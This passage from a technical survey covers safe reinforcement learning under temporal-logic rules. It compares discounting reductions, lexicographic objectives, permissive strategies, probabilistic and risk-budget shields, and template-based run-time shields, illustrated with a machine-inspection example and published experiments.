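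Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this reduction can mislead a learning algorithm that uses no discounting. If the algorithm initially estimates that success is certain from every state, it may never lower those estimates. They replace the exit with two discount factors. A visit to a target gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later reward by γ_B, while every other step multiplies it by γ. As both factors approach one, with 1 − γ shrinking much faster than 1 − γ_B, a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the rule.

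How close the factors must be to one depends on how long the agent takes between visits to C. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, an agent that visits C every second step has a value of 0.99, measured at C. An agent that visits every thousandth step keeps the rule just as reliably, but its value is only 0.10. That value also approaches one as γ does, but at any fixed setting, a policy that is certain to keep the rule can score worse than one that might break it but reaches C sooner.

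According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), it is well known that no general translation from LTL to discounted reward preserves optimal policies. This is consistent with the result of Bozkurt and colleagues, because their discount factors must exceed a threshold that depends on the MDP, while a general translation has to fix the reward without knowing the transition probabilities.

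The same paper shows that average reward does not solve the problem if rewards depend only on the current transition. Its example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that does so spends the rest of its time driving elsewhere, so its long-run average equals that of a car that never visits, and if one is optimal, the other is too. The paper proves that a translation to average reward always exists if a finite automaton, called a reward machine, tracks the past and sets the rewards.

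These guarantees have been hard to use. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that existing methods with guarantees don't make clear how to choose their key parameters in practice, and need so much experience that they become resource-intensive or intractable.

### Putting the rule first and the reward second

A lexicographic method ranks policies first by the probability that they satisfy the rule and uses reward only to break ties. If some policy satisfies the rule with probability one, this is the same problem as maximising reward among the policies that do. If no policy does, the lexicographic method still gives an answer, although the almost-sure formulation has no solution.

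Suppose switching the machine on takes one step and breaks it with probability 0.05. No policy can then satisfy the rule with probability one, but an agent that never rushes and keeps inspecting satisfies it with probability 0.95. The lexicographic method therefore still rules out rushing, and it maximises reward among the policies that reach 0.95. The supremum is 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55.

When the model is known, the designer first deletes every action that lowers the highest attainable probability of success, as in the test by Savas and colleagues. The designer then looks for the most rewarding policy that uses only the remaining actions. As in the almost-sure case, there may be no best policy, but a switching policy can come close to the supremum.

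The strict ranking has two drawbacks. As under the almost-sure rule, the agent must avoid even the smallest risk, however much reward it gives up. And if the rule cannot hold at all, it no longer affects which policy is chosen. For example, when every trip to C carries a 1% risk of breaking the machine, all policies satisfy the rule with probability zero, so they tie and the method selects the one that earns the most, which is to rush until the machine breaks. A designer who wants to protect the machine in that case has to add "never break the machine" as a separate requirement.

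Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, try to obtain the lexicographic ranking from a single objective that a neural network can learn. They maximise

R + λV,

where R is the discounted task reward and V is a score for satisfying the rule. The score uses eventual discounting, described earlier, which ignores the time between visits to a target. They assume that every policy with less than the highest score falls short of it by at least some ε. If λ exceeds (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min bound the reward for a single step, a shortfall in V then costs more than any possible gain in task reward. The best policy for the sum therefore has the highest score, and it earns the most task reward among the policies that do.

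The assumption fails for the machine if the agent may count its inspections. An agent that keeps inspecting forever scores 9, while one that stops after m inspections scores 9(1 − 0.9ᵐ), which gets arbitrarily close to 9 as m grows. Shah and colleagues note that the assumption always holds for a finite set of stationary policies. With rushing removed, the machine has two deterministic stationary policies, which score 0 and 9, so ε = 9 and the threshold for λ is 1.11. But above this threshold, the better of the two policies is to go to C at every opportunity, which earns no task reward, just as with the fixed bonus.

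Randomised policies do better. An agent that goes to C with any positive probability δ scores the full 9, so for every positive λ it beats "always work" if δ is small enough. But a smaller δ is always better, so the objective has no maximum. Shah and colleagues define their goal as a policy that attains the maximum, and no such policy exists for this machine.

In practice ε is usually unknown, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a parameter to tune and suggest, for example, raising it until the learned policy stops changing much. Stating the rule separately was supposed to avoid the search for weights, but one weight must still be tuned.

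They also found that agents could ignore the rule because the reward for following it came too rarely. In one task, an agent had to cycle through a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one, and it earned task reward in purple regions. It got no reward for the rule until it completed a whole cycle, so it learned only to visit nearby purple regions. They fixed this by rewarding each step of progress around a cycle of the rule's automaton, at most once per cycle. Without that limit, the agent could collect these rewards forever by repeating part of the cycle and never completing it. With the extra rewards, the agent learned both to follow the rule and to collect task reward.

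Zeitler and colleagues also object to an earlier lexicographic learning method by Voloshin and others. That method guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is close to the highest possible. It may therefore return a policy that satisfies the rule with probability below one, even when another policy satisfies it with probability one.

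## How can learning be confined to actions that keep the rule within reach?

A penalty deters rushing only if it is large enough, and an agent still incurs it while learning. A designer who knows which actions can lead out of the winning region can remove them before learning starts. In the machine example, the agent can then choose only "work", "go" or "return", and any algorithm that maximises reward can learn which of them bring reward.

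Unlike setting a penalty, this does not require knowing how likely a rush is to break the machine.

### Computing the allowed actions before learning

Wen and colleagues described this approach in 2015 for an agent that faces an adversary and does not know its rewards in advance. It has two steps:

1. Compute a permissive strategy, which allows a set of actions in each situation instead of choosing one. Every run that it allows must satisfy the rule.
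2. Delete all other actions, and let a reinforcement learning algorithm find the most rewarding behaviour among those that remain.

The designer can therefore ensure that the rule holds before anyone has specified the reward. Engineers know the traffic rules when they build a self-driving car, for example, but the car may learn the passenger's preferences only from feedback on the road.

By their definition, a permissive strategy must include every run that any memoryless winning strategy can produce. It is maximally permissive if it includes the runs of all winning strategies. Then the first step discards nothing useful, and the second step can find the best reward attainable under the rule.

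Safety rules always have a maximally permissive strategy. For "never break the machine", it allows everything except "rush". The rule about inspections has no such strategy, because a strategy that allows up to ten steps of work between inspections satisfies it, but so does one that allows eleven, and so on. A strategy with no limit would also allow the agent to work for ever without an inspection, which breaks the rule.

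In Wen and colleagues' experiments, restricting the actions did not reduce the reward when the rule only forbade collisions between two robots on a four-by-four grid. The learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, the highest possible for a robot that needs zero, one, two or three moves to reach a rewarding position. When the robot also had to keep returning to certain corner cells of a smaller grid, a permissive strategy without memory limited the reward to 5.74. The strategy with a counter and a limit of 20 moves, described earlier, raised it to 9.86.

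### A shield before or after the choice

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put the restriction in a shield, a separate component between the agent and its environment. They computed the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The model can omit anything irrelevant to safety, and the agent can be a neural network whose workings the designer does not understand.

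In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Whenever the agent opens or closes the inlet valve, it must leave the valve in that position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while zero to one litre per second flows out. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The agent still learns for itself which water levels save energy.

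Alshiekh and colleagues find the allowed actions by treating the environment as an opponent. For a safety rule, this is no stricter than requiring probability one, provided the model contains only transitions that can occur. For a recurrence rule, it can be much too strict, because an opponent could make every attempt fail even when at least one would almost surely succeed under random transitions. The designer should therefore compute the winning region of the MDP first, and then give the shield the safety rule "stay in this region".

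A shield can act before the agent chooses:

1. The shield reads the current state and lists the allowed actions.
2. The agent picks one of them.
3. The environment carries it out and returns a reward and a new state.

Or it can act afterwards:

1. The agent proposes any action.
2. The shield passes the action on if it is allowed, and otherwise substitutes one that is.
3. The environment carries out the resulting action, and the agent learns which action that was and what it earned.

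The two versions need the same information. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that a designer can turn a shield of the first type into the second by picking one action from the list.

An agent that chooses from a list of allowed actions never spends time on forbidden ones, but its learning algorithm must handle a set of options that changes from state to state. A shield that corrects the agent's proposals also works with an already trained policy, and the agent need not be designed for it. During training, however, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about an action that it proposed but did not take.

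Suppose the shield replaces every "rush" with "work". If the agent credits "rush" with the reward that "work" earned, both actions appear to be worth 10, and the trained agent may propose "rush" at every step. This does no harm until someone removes the shield. If the agent instead records a punishment of −1 for "rush", that action appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the agent learns to prefer "work". Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training in both cases, because a punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

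The agent can also submit a ranked list of proposals. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent can learn about several actions in one step.

### Why the agent can still learn the best allowed policy

A shielded environment is itself an MDP. Its states pair the original states with the shield's state, and its only actions are those the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield. Such an algorithm then finds the best reward that the shield allows.

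The argument has two conditions. First, if the shield has a memory, the agent must be able to observe it. In the water tank, whether the agent may close the valve depends on when the agent last opened it, so an agent that sees only the water level would find that the same choice sometimes works and sometimes does not. Second, if the shield replaces actions, it must do so in a fixed way or with fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the environment would keep changing while the agent learned.

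Many neural-network algorithms are not guaranteed to converge, even without a shield. A shielded agent trained with such an algorithm may learn a poor policy, but it stays safe because safety depends only on the shield.

With "rush" removed, an algorithm that converges will find "always work", which breaks the machine's rule. The shield keeps the agent in states from which it can still satisfy the rule, but doesn't make it do so. The learned policy can serve as the first phase of a switching policy, but an agent meant to keep pursuing reward needs another mechanism to send it to C.

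In their 2017 experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues used shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. The shielded agents did not violate their safety rules. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one. In Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar benefits. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. With shields that tolerated a small risk, it reached a high reward early and slipped only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. In another grid world, an adversary pursued the agent. A zero-risk shield let the agent concentrate on the task, whereas an unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

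Lava reduces the agent's reward, so in that task the shield mostly blocks actions that a well-trained agent would avoid anyway. The machine is a harder case because the forbidden action gives the highest reward. A shield may still speed up learning there, but the agent learns a less rewarding policy than it would without the shield.

### Why zero risk is the favourable case

A shield should stop every dangerous policy and leave harmless ones alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define these two properties for a limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state:

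- A shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, stays within the limit.
- A shield is maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that already stays within the limit.

When the limit is zero, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which Heck and colleagues call the classical shield, has both properties. It also needs no memory beyond the current state, or the current state of the product if the rule needs an automaton.

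When the risk must be zero, each action can be judged separately. An action is allowed exactly when all its possible next states are safe, meaning that some policy can avoid the bad state from there with probability one. Any policy that might take a forbidden action has a positive risk, so blocking that action never rules out a policy that meets the limit. An agent that takes only allowed actions stays in safe states, however it combines them.

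However, the shield's permissiveness depends on the model. If the water tank's inlet never delivered more than one litre per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96 litres, but a shield built for two litres per second would still forbid it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every blocked action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far. If the real environment does something that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

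### Why no shield can do both when some risk is allowed

Heck and colleagues prove that the two properties are incompatible for some MDPs when the limit is strictly between zero and one. In their example, the agent moves to place A or B with probability 0.5 each. In either place, it can take a safe action or a risky action that leads straight to the bad state. The limit is 0.5.

| Action at A | Action at B | Probability of reaching the bad state |
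|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive here. A maximally permissive shield must allow the risky action at A, because the policy might take the safe action at B and so stay within the limit. By the same reasoning, it must allow the risky action at B. It therefore also allows the policy that takes the risky action in both places, which reaches the bad state with certainty.

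The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one of them. At A, it has no information about what the agent would have done at B.

A random first step extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the first step takes the agent to the bad state with probability 0.05, into the example with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a place where nothing can happen. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk within the example is at most 0.5.

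The same conflict can arise in the machine when a rush breaks it with probability 0.1 and the limit is also 0.1. Deterministic policies cause no conflict, because the machine has only one surviving history at any time, so the shield can count rushes and block the second. But suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to rush or work, which carries a risk of 0.05. If it rushes later only when the coin came up "work", the total risk is 0.1. If it rushes later only after surviving an initial rush, the total is 0.095. Both policies are within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must allow the later rush after either history. It therefore also allows a policy that rushes later after both, with a total risk of 0.145.

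### Weaker guarantees

Earlier shields for probabilistic safety judged each action by itself, with a parameter δ setting how much more dangerous it could be than the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues show that such δ-shields guarantee neither property. In the machine example, a shield that accepts up to 0.1 of additional risk per action allows every rush, so an agent that keeps rushing will almost surely break the machine. With any lower tolerance, the shield never allows a rush. No shield without memory can do better, because if it lets the agent rush at W with any positive probability, the agent can keep rushing forever.

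Heck and colleagues therefore use the history. Their optimistic shield adds up the additional risk the agent has taken along the observed run, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. It allows any action that keeps the sum within the limit, as if the agent took no additional risk on other runs. This shield never interferes with a policy within the limit. But in the example with A and B it allows both risky actions, so it is not safe. It guarantees only that the choices along any one run are compatible with some safe policy.

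The pessimistic shield assumes that all other runs are as dangerous as they could be, and allows a risky choice only once the agent has given up enough dangerous opportunities to make up for it. This is safe, but it may block a policy that is within the limit while the observed choices also fit a dangerous one. In the machine example, the shield never allows a rush, because however long the agent works, it could still rush for ever afterwards, so working never counts as giving up a dangerous opportunity.

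Saturated shields lie between the two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the example with A and B, one saturated shield allows the risky action at A and forbids it at B, and another does the opposite. Others divide the risk, allowing the risky action with probability at most p at A and at most 1 − p at B. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly.

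One procedure approximates a shield from records of the agent's behaviour. It starts from the classical shield and goes through the recorded choices one at a time, adding a choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The result depends on the order of the records. If the risky action at A comes first, the procedure accepts it and later rejects the one at B.

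The shield can also grow while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the risky action at A whenever the agent was at A, and the risky action at B whenever the agent was at B. The agent would then always reach the bad state.

### How much do classical shields block?

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem, and two drone deliveries with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. On each task they tested an agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and one that acted at random. They measured the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed over 50-step episodes. The table gives the results for the agent that ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2. The recorded shield is the one built from earlier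 behaviour, here a million steps.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the classical shield | Choices allowed by the recorded shield | Risk with the recorded shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% | 96.8% | 0.125 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% | 90.8% | 0.097 |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 20.7% | 65.6% | 0.200 |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 16.0% | 74.3% | 0.200 |

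Requiring zero risk can be very restrictive. In the corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices even though the agent was already within the limit. In most cases, a shield built during operation was only slightly less permissive than one built from earlier records, but in the small drone task the share of allowed choices fell from 65.6% to 53.8%.

The advantage mostly disappears when the limit is strict. With a limit of 0.01 in the small drone task, the recorded shield allowed 21.8% of choices, barely more than the classical one. In the corridor, it had no advantage at a limit of 0.05. It also did no better than the classical shield for the random agent in the small drone task, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history. A shield without memory, which applies what it has accepted to every history that ends in the same state, did better in that case.

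The shields without a safety guarantee sometimes allowed risk far above the limit. With a limit of 0.01, one δ-shield left the power-management agent's risk at 0.479, and the random agent in the large drone task reached a bad state with probability 0.785 under the optimistic shield.

These figures do not show how much reward an agent loses under a classical shield, because Heck and colleagues did not measure reward. Blocking an action may lose the agent a lot of reward or none. In the earlier calculations, an agent allowed a 1% risk of breaking the machine can earn 10.11 if a rush breaks it with probability 0.1, and about 22.9 if the probability is 0.001. The classical shield blocks rushing in both cases, so the agent loses 0.11 in the first and about 12.9 in the second.

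### Carrying a risk budget in the state

The impossibility proof assumes that the shield receives no information about what the agent would do on other runs. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this obstacle by making the agent divide up its risk in advance. They add a number to the state, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses how to act and also assigns a budget to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

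- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk attainable from it. An unsafe state therefore always needs a budget of 1.

With A and B, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to A and 0 to B and take the risky action only at A, or do the reverse. Taking the risky action at both would require a budget of 1 at each, and the average of 1 would exceed the limit of 0.5. The shield therefore blocks the dangerous policy while allowing every safe one. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues, whose shields must work with any agent that only proposes actions. An agent with a budget must also learn how to allocate it, and a policy trained without one cannot use this shield unchanged.

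The machine shows how the budget limits probabilities instead of actions. Let a rush break the machine with probability 0.1, and let the agent have a budget of b at W. If it rushes with probability x, the machine breaks with probability 0.1x, and X needs a budget of 1. The new budget b′ at W must therefore satisfy

0.1x + (1 − 0.1x) b′ ≤ b.

Since b′ cannot be negative, x is at most 10b. With b = 0.01, the agent may rush with probability 0.1, which uses up the budget, or with a smaller probability, which leaves some for later. If it rushed with probability 0.0101 at every step, the budget would run out after about ten steps. Under a budget on discounted cost, the same agent could keep rushing at that rate for ever and would eventually break the machine.

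Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any stationary policy on the enlarged MDP stays within the limit, and that the best such policy achieves as much reward as any safe policy. The optimality result requires the exact lowest attainable risk of every state. If the algorithm only has upper bounds on these risks, the agent is still safe, and its best reward approaches the optimum as the bounds improve, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. When the limit is zero, the shield is almost the same as the classical one.

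They compared their shield with PPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and CPO. The tasks included grid worlds with bombs or lava, and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states even after they left the coins out of the safety model. The limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the bomb and lava tasks. The Lagrangian method and CPO appeared to learn the safety constraint, but neither earned a high reward in every task. The shielded agent learned more slowly than plain PPO, especially where the shortest route was too dangerous. They did not test a classical shield, so it is unclear how much more reward the agent earned with a risk budget than it would have under a ban on all risk.

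*SC2* (2026) extends the method from one limit to nested requirements about probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test requirements of the form "with probability at least q, the agent always remains in situations from which it has at least a 60% chance of never becoming unsafe". A situation that falls below 60% might be one where a human operator should take over. A run therefore counts as a failure if the agent enters such a situation, even if it never becomes unsafe.

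The state now includes a promised probability for each condition about the future in the requirement, and a record of which sub-requirements currently hold. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and the promises that will apply in each possible next state. The shield rejects this combination if no policy could keep the new promises, or if they are too weak on average to support the current ones.

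To apply this to a neural network, the program mixes the network's output with a combination known to be safe, in whatever proportion brings the result within the allowed set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent then satisfies the requirement at all times, including during training. They also prove that the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much as any safe policy. The second guarantee applies only to that best policy, which a neural network may fail to find.

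The experiments test SC2 on a data-buffer task, a grid world with bombs and two sizes of Pacman, with q set to 0.5 and 0.9. Each result is the average of three training runs, or five for the larger Pacman. The experiments compare the rewards under the two requirements, but they don't compare SC2 with a classical shield or any other algorithm. They show that an agent can learn under nested requirements, while the argument that the method is safe and optimal depends on the proofs.

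SC2's logic covers only conditions that a run can violate at a definite moment, so it cannot express "visit C infinitely often". Both budget methods also require the transition probabilities that affect safety, whereas a classical shield requires only a list of which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement. It proves that, under certain conditions, a budget-based shield need not exclude any safe policy even when the probabilities are uncertain. Other methods learn what they need from experience, so their safety depends on the accuracy of the learned estimates. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), for example, bounds the expected cost during training in terms of the error in a learned estimate of future cost.

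## How can the agent be made to meet recurring obligations while it pursues reward?

A shield that blocks rushing keeps inspections possible, but it still lets the agent work forever without ever going to C. Another mechanism has to send the agent to C again and again without reducing its reward much.

### Why a shield cannot block endless delay

The rule about inspections has no maximally permissive strategy, because it allows every finite delay but not an endless one. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proved in *Permissive strategies* that a game against an opponent has a maximally permissive strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, where every run that stays in the winning region wins.

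The proof starts from an infinite run that stays in the winning region but breaks the rule, such as one where the agent works for ever. For every finite beginning of this run, some winning strategy allows that beginning and then does what the rule requires. A maximally permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings. Whether a strategy allows a move depends only on the finite history so far, so a strategy that allows every finite beginning of a run also allows the whole run. The maximally permissive strategy would therefore let the agent work for ever, so it would not be a winning strategy.

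Bernet and colleagues use a permissive strategy, which has to cover every memoryless winning strategy but not every winning strategy. To find one, they add counters that turn the rule into a safety rule. For a Büchi condition, one counter records how many non-target states the agent has visited since the last target, and it must not exceed the total number of non-target states. A memoryless winning strategy never exceeds this limit, because the agent would have to visit some state twice without reaching a target in between, and could then repeat that loop forever.

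W is the only non-target state in the machine's winning region, so the limit is 1. The agent must therefore go to C at every opportunity, and it earns no reward. Higher limits also satisfy the rule and allow more reward, but they are just deadlines of the kind described earlier.

### Exploration keeps the rule

The agent can ensure inspections without a deadline by choosing its actions at random. Suppose it uses only actions that keep it in the winning region, and chooses each of them with at least some fixed probability δ > 0. If there are n states and p is the smallest positive transition probability, the agent reaches a target within n steps with probability at least (δp)ⁿ, whatever happened before. By the same reasoning as for the winning region, it visits targets infinitely often with probability one.

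This argument allows the policy to change at every step, so it also covers an agent that is still learning. Many learning algorithms usually take the best-known action and occasionally a random one. If a shield blocks rushing, such an agent obeys the machine's rule throughout training, however wrong its estimates are. It can break the rule only after training, when the designer switches off exploration and the agent may settle on "always work".

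Reducing exploration over time can have the same effect if the reduction is slow enough. If the agent goes to C with probability 1/(k + 1) at its k-th decision at W, the chance that it has not gone by decision N is 1/(N + 1). This tends to zero, and a similar calculation applies after each trip, so the agent keeps inspecting. If the probability is 1/(k + 1)² instead, the agent has a one-half chance of never inspecting, and with probability one it inspects only finitely many times.

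The argument applies only to Büchi conditions, so a rule such as "rush only finitely often" first needs the product described earlier.

### How much reward exploration costs, and how rare the visits become

Wen and Topcu's bound on departures from the reward-optimal actions, which is about 0.001 for the machine when ε = 0.1, also limits how much the agent may explore. A worst-case calculation leads to the same formula. Let p be the probability of a departure at each step, and D the largest expected loss from any state. A departure can lose at most everything the agent could have earned, R_max/(1 − γ). After a reward-optimal action, the agent can lose at most D from the next step onwards, which is worth γD now. Therefore

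D ≤ p · R_max/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · γD.

Setting D equal to ε and solving for p gives the bound.

An agent that goes to C with probability 0.001 makes about 1,000 decisions at W for each trip, and one gap in a hundred lasts more than 4,600 steps. A longer route makes the gaps far longer. Suppose the agent needed five steps to reach the station, and at each of them the reward-optimal action led straight back to W. It would have to make five unlikely choices in a row, which happens on average once in 10¹⁵ attempts. It would still satisfy the rule with probability one, but inspections would be too rare for anyone to observe.

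Anand and colleagues make a similar point about trained policies. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a fixed policy that gives every action positive probability satisfies a Büchi condition almost surely, but in practice it visits the targets extremely rarely. More randomness helps little, because the agent then wanders through the whole state space instead of heading for a target.

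### Strategy templates

To guide the agent towards its targets, a designer needs to know which actions make progress. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, introduced a compact way to record this. Their strategy template has three parts:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
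- Live groups, which are sets of actions. If the agent visits the states where a group's actions are available infinitely often, it must take some action from the group infinitely often.

For the machine, "rush" is unsafe and "go" forms a live group by itself. In the variant where rushing is harmless but must eventually stop, "rush" is co-live.

The machine's template covers every policy that surely keeps the rule, including those with ever-longer gaps between trips. This does not contradict Bernet and colleagues, because a template is not a strategy in their sense. A live group is a condition on the whole infinite run, so it can rule out working forever while allowing any finite stretch of work. But it does not specify when the agent must make each trip.

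For a Büchi condition, the algorithm first finds the winning region and marks every action that may lead out of it as unsafe. It then works backwards from the targets:

1. Add all states from which every continuation leads to the set found so far.
2. Find the states from which the agent can enter this set in one step. The actions that do so form a live group.
3. Add these states to the set, and repeat until it covers the region.

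If the station is five steps away, this produces five live groups, one for each step of the route. In the worst case, the algorithm takes no longer than the standard method for finding a single winning strategy. Another version of the algorithm handles rules that must hold with probability one.

Templates are also easy to combine. If a designer adds a second recurring obligation, the program can usually merge the two templates without solving the whole problem again. It has to recompute only if the templates conflict, for instance when one forbids an action that the other needs. The method can fail to find a joint solution that exists, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark problems in the 2023 tests.

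### Shifting the probabilities at run time

In 2025, Anand and colleagues built a run-time shield from such templates. They call it STARs, short for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". It takes a policy that someone has already trained and changes the action probabilities as the agent runs. Let μ(a) be the probability that the trained policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield replaces it with

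- 0 if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − η × (how often the agent has already taken a in this state) if a is co-live;
- μ(a) + η × (how often the agent has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions) if a belongs to a live group;
- μ(a) otherwise.

The shield sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then sets every probability of θ or less to zero and rescales again. The enforcement parameter η controls how quickly the pressure to comply builds, and the cut-off θ ensures that the agent eventually must comply.

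Suppose the trained policy for the machine almost always works. After c steps of work without a trip, "go" has a weight of about ηc and "work" a weight of about 1, so the agent goes with probability ηc/(1 + ηc). With η = 0.01, this is 9% after 10 steps and 50% after 100. Once the agent has been back at W c times with c at least

(1/θ − 1)/η,

the probability of "work" falls to the cut-off and the agent has to go. The following table gives the results for θ = 0.00001.

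| Enforcement parameter η | Mean steps of work between trips | Discounted reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 9.17 | 0.87 |
| 0.0001 | 125.7 | 9.98 | 0.98 |

An agent that goes to C with a fixed probability of 0.0079 inspects as often as the shielded agent in the last row, but earns a discounted reward of only 9.85. The shielded agent earns more because it rarely leaves during the first few dozen steps, which count most toward discounted reward. About one in 2,700 of its gaps between inspections lasts more than 400 steps, compared with one in 24 for the fixed-probability agent.

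The cut-off also imposes a very loose deadline. With η = 0.01 and θ = 0.00001, the agent could in principle work about 10 million times before it had to go. Raising θ to 0.05 lowers this limit to 1,900, but also prevents the agent from going during the first few steps after each trip.

### What the theorems guarantee

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template for any positive η and θ. A co-live action loses all its probability once it has been used more than 1/η times, and the counter for a neglected live group grows until the cut-off removes the alternatives. The agent therefore satisfies the rule from any state in the winning region, either surely or almost surely, depending on the kind of template the designer computed. The trained policy must give every action some probability. If it put all its probability on "rush", the shield would have nothing left to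 redistribute, so the designer would first have to add a little probability to each action.

A further theorem limits how much the shield changes early behaviour. For any length l and tolerance ε, there are values of η and θ small enough that every history of length l from which the rule can still hold loses less than ε of its original probability. The guarantee for discounted reward follows from this, provided that all states are winning. For the machine with ε = 0.1, the discounted reward from all steps after the first 51 totals less than 0.05, so the shield only has to leave the first 51 steps nearly unchanged, and a small η does that. The designer can make all the machine's states winning by deleting "rush" before training.

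Early steps don't affect average reward, so the proof instead bounds how much the shield changes the policy in the long run. Under a Büchi condition, if all states are winning and the agent can get between any two in either direction, suitable parameters bring the average reward within ε of the trained policy's. In the machine example, an average of 0.99 requires about 198 steps of work between trips, or η ≈ 0.00004. The theorem extends to parity conditions if, from every state with an odd number, the agent can also reach a state with a higher even number.

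These results show that good parameters exist but give little practical help in choosing them. The values in the proofs depend on the trained policy's action probabilities and can be extremely small if the policy is nearly deterministic. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, the result for average reward also covers a case in which the trained policy already satisfies the rule almost surely without a shield. In that case, the shield helps by making visits more frequent.

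How much more frequent the inspections become depends on the route. For templates that ensure the rule holds surely, Anand and colleagues prove a lower bound on the frequency that rises with η but shrinks by a constant factor with each additional live group. On the five-step route, if the trained policy turns back at every step, the agent needs many visits to each place before the pressure there moves it to the next. It makes about 33 billion decisions at W for each inspection when η = 0.0001, and about 4,300 when η = 0.1. A distant target may therefore need a much larger η than a near one.

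An operator can also change η while the agent is running, for example by raising it when a robot's battery is low. The rule still holds as long as η never falls below some positive minimum. If η kept shrinking quickly enough, the agent could stop inspecting, just as it can when exploration fades too fast.

### The 2025 experiments

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on a simulated robot in 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, with walls between some cells. They first trained the robot to maximise average reward, ignoring the rule. The shield then had to make the robot visit a target region repeatedly. In 189 grids, the rewarding cells were far from the targets (70% to 90% of the grid's width), and in the other 194 they were close (10% to 20%). Each test started from a random position and lasted 100,000 steps.

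The comparison method only added randomness to the trained policy. At a similar average reward, robots with STARs visited the targets much more often. Extra randomness could not raise the visit frequency above a very low level, whereas STARs reached high frequencies when the robot gave up enough reward. As η increased, the robot visited the targets more often and its average reward fell, more steeply in the grids where the targets were far away.

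Random actions are a weak baseline, because most of them do not lead towards a target in a grid. A counter that interrupts the robot every k steps and sends it to the nearest target by the shortest path would be a stronger one. On the machine, a counter with the same average gap earns the same average reward as STARs and slightly more discounted reward. The experiments therefore support the claim that guided visits lose less reward than accidental ones, but they don't show that pushing the robot gradually towards a target is better than sending it there on a fixed schedule. Anand and colleagues could not compare STARs with the closest existing shields because the tools were not available, and they tested only average reward.

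Anand and colleagues also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander. The trained policy landed the craft safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad, and the shield had to steer it there. The shield's template came from a grid that approximated the lander's continuous positions and movements. They published recordings with and without the shield but no success rates, so this is only a demonstration. The theorems apply to the lander only if the grid represents its possible movements correctly.

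### An earlier way to weigh interference

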